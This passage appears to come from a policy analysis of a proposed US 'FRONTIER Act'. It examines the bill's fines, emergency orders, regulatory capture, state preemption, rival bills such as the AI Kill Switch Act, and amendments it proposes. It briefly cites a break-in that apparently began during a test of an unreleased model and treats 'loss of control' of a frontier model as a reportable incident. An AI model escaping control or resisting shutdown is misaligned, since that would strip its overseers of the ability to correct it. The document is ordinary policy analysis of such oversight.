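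The list of fineable offences seems to contain a mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which no developer could violate, but omits the next one, which requires developers and IVOs to keep their records for five years. Under the current list, Alder could destroy its assessment records without breaching any listed provision.

The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly make material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. Federal law on false statements to the government would still cover a deliberate lie. A careless report would put only the IVO's licence at risk.

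### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that concluded Alder's model posed such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's order could cover development, internal use and sales, and could extend to later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It could also be narrow, for example blocking only biology questions.

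| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Warning to the company | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | A hearing on the provisional order, if the company asked for one |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Court review | Not until a final order follows, except for certain constitutional claims | In federal court in Washington, D.C.; the order stays in force unless the court suspends it |
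| Publication | To Congress within three days | To Congress within three days, and to the public with redactions |

Anyone who defied an order could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must share the information relied on. The Secretary also decides the case or picks the hearing officer, which makes these protections a little weaker than they sound. A court later reviews only whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves the Secretary plenty of discretion.

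The short deadlines could hurt the government too. If Alder waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing, the Secretary can take until day 40 to rule and then has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A company could therefore outlast an order by holding back the decisive test log for six weeks, and the bill doesn't let a judge extend the order when that happens.

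The trigger is vague and broad. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any "foreseeable and material" risk that meets the casualty or damage thresholds. Read literally, the definition covers a distant disaster as long as the risk exists today. The Secretary also doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits, so the government could stop a model that an IVO had properly passed. That may be the right result for a possible pandemic. But "material" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000, and companies and courts would have to guess which.

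Section 8 would be the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the export control order that shut off Anthropic's newest models in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have received the reasons for that order within three days. The public might still not have seen them, because the order lasted 18 days and the bill requires publication only of final orders. The government could avoid the section by giving some other reason, such as espionage, and the company would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

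The constitutional exception might not help a company that the government was punishing for its opinions. It covers claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A claim that a particular order was retaliation doesn't obviously fit, so Anthropic might have had to wait up to 45 days to bring it. Congress could add retaliation claims to the exception in one line.

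### Who could bend the regulator

The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint her, with no Senate vote or fixed term in the text, and would only need to consult her before issuing an emergency order. One cabinet member would therefore control both licensing and emergency orders, and a president who wanted lenient treatment for a company would have to persuade only that person.

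The office would also have little ability to find things out for itself. The bill doesn't mention the government's testing centre, CAISI. It lets the Under Secretary read IVO reports and order new ones, but not test a model. The only fee it creates pays for the register of large developers, so everything else would depend on yearly appropriations. (The register does have one useful side effect. Private developers must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company, which would make it easier to check whether an evaluator's donors have a stake in it.)

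Companies would have a permanent reason to lobby over the thresholds, because the Under Secretary could raise but never lower them. As training methods improve, models as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models will take less computing to train and fall outside the law. The bill requires her to take such advances into account but forbids lowering the thresholds, the only change those advances would justify. It should let her raise or lower them, and require a vote in Congress before any increase that would release a company already covered.

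IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Congress borrowed the definition of that term from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. There is a decent argument for some protection, since no evaluator could insure itself against a trillion-dollar disaster and few would apply for a licence without protection. But near-total immunity also removes a reason to be careful. Liability for negligence, capped at perhaps ten times the yearly fee, would be insurable and would still give IVOs that reason.

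Two provisions work against capture. The Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive reports and could sue for the same fines. If Commerce ignored Alder's failing filter, an attorney general in Illinois might still act. The federal Attorney General could limit state enforcement by suing first, since a federal case blocks new state cases over the same violations and freezes any already under way. A weak federal case that ended in a lenient settlement could protect Alder from all fifty states, so a judge should have the power to lift the freeze if the federal case stalls.

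The July bill drops the June draft's whistleblower section, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on GreaterWrong, calls the omission odd because any member of the public could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. An employee could use this channel too, but the bill wouldn't protect her job afterwards. The analysis proposes restoring the June language as a tenth section, which seems the easiest of the suggested improvements.

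### Displacing state law

The most disputed part is section 9, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for people who use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchasing.

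The bill's preemption of state law is much narrower than in earlier attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June draft would have preempted state rules for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A letter against it was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, came to support the bill after the sponsors limited preemption to risks the federal framework covers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the sponsors also dropped the time limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent.

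Supporters of preemption point to the cost of many different rules. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. The figure rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, including 131 new ones in 2025, while section 9 would mainly override three similar statutes. The case for uniformity is therefore weaker here than the estimate suggests, although a fourth or fifth state could add conflicting audit rules.

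Three problems with section 9 have little to do with whether preemption is a good idea.

- **Timing.** The section would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, and the channel for reporting incidents could take six months to open. If the president signed on 1 March 2027, California's and New York's frameworks would become unenforceable that day and no federal duty would replace them until March 2028.
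- **Coverage.** The federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state rules protects every AI developer. A state could not require a safety framework from a company whose smaller model helped people make nerve agents, even though the federal law would ask nothing of it.
- **Survival in court.** *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might itself fail judicial review. If a court struck down the emergency powers or the IVO rules and left section 9 standing, the states could not fill the gap.

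Trahan's November summary would turn the federal ceiling into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would give way. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Its director, Alan Butler, said on 1 December that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state law that requires incident reports within 24 hours but no audits would be stricter than the federal law on one point and weaker on another. The workable answer is for courts to compare the laws one duty at a time, so that the state's 24-hour rule survives and the federal audit requirement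 also applies.

### The rival proposals

Other members of Congress want the government to do the checking. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, under which the Energy Department would test advanced models. Any developer that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed government review of models, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a new federal agency. All of these proposals avoid the FRONTIER Act's weakest feature, which is that developers choose their own verifiers, but they have the usual drawback that government testers depend on budgets and ministers.

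Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a simpler bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured tests. It might therefore not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it, because that bill makes "loss of control" of a frontier model a reportable incident, with no exception for tests.

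| Proposal | Who checks | What can stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor and an IVO, both chosen by the developer | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | A ban on release for companies that don't take part | At least $1 million a day |
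| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody in advance; companies report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security, after an incident | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
| Anthropic's plan | An outside evaluator and CAISI | A federal agency, for missing evaluations or a finding of significant risk | Rises with worldwide revenue and repeated violations |

Amodei's version is the closest to the FRONTIER Act and improves on it in two ways. A missing evaluation would be grounds for blocking a model, so a company couldn't get around evaluation by refusing access and paying the daily fine. Amodei also wants the federal rules to be a floor that states may exceed, as Trahan now does. However, critics objected to the strict standard for blocking a model in Anthropic's leaked draft, so any bill based on the plan would need the same close reading. The FRONTIER Act has neither the waiting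 period Amodei proposed in November nor an antitrust exemption. It would make companies more careful under a common set of rules but wouldn't help them slow down together.

The politics favour some version of the floor. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu, who joins the House leadership that month, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. It is less clear whether Obernolte would support a floor or whether Trump would sign one. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected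 a comprehensive law within a year.

### Amendments

| Question | Strength of the July text | Gap | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Three tiers spare small companies the costliest duties | Misses a big spender with little revenue; thresholds can only rise | Use either test, not both; let thresholds fall as well |
| Standard | Judges adequacy, not just compliance | Compares total benefit with total risk, which nobody can measure well | Require every safeguard worth more than it costs; publish pass marks for the worst dangers |
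| Selection | IVOs lose their licences for missing dangers | The developer chooses; no deadline for the first licence | Random assignment, fees from a pool, a fixed term, and a licensing deadline |
| Re-checks | The Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment | None is required, and the government can't test models | CAISI re-checks a random fifth of findings |
| Correction | Reports reach government and company together | The company may only have to answer | Recommendations bind after 30 days unless the Under Secretary waives them in writing |
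| Fines | They grow every day | Too small for the largest companies; none for IVOs | Tie the cap to revenue; fine IVOs for false or careless reports |
| Emergency orders | Narrow orders, time limits, reasons to Congress | No level of risk defined; retaliation claims may have to wait | State a level of risk; allow retaliation claims at once; let a judge extend an order if the company obstructs |
| Capture | State attorneys general can sue; yearly reports on the IVO market | The Secretary picks the Under Secretary; broad immunity for IVOs | Senate confirmation and a fixed term; capped liability for negligence |
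| Insiders | Anyone can report an incident confidentially | No protection from dismissal | Restore the June draft's whistleblower section |
| State law | Preemption covers only three areas | Starts before the federal duties and protects companies that have none | Make the federal law a floor, and displace a state duty only once a federal one applies to the same company |
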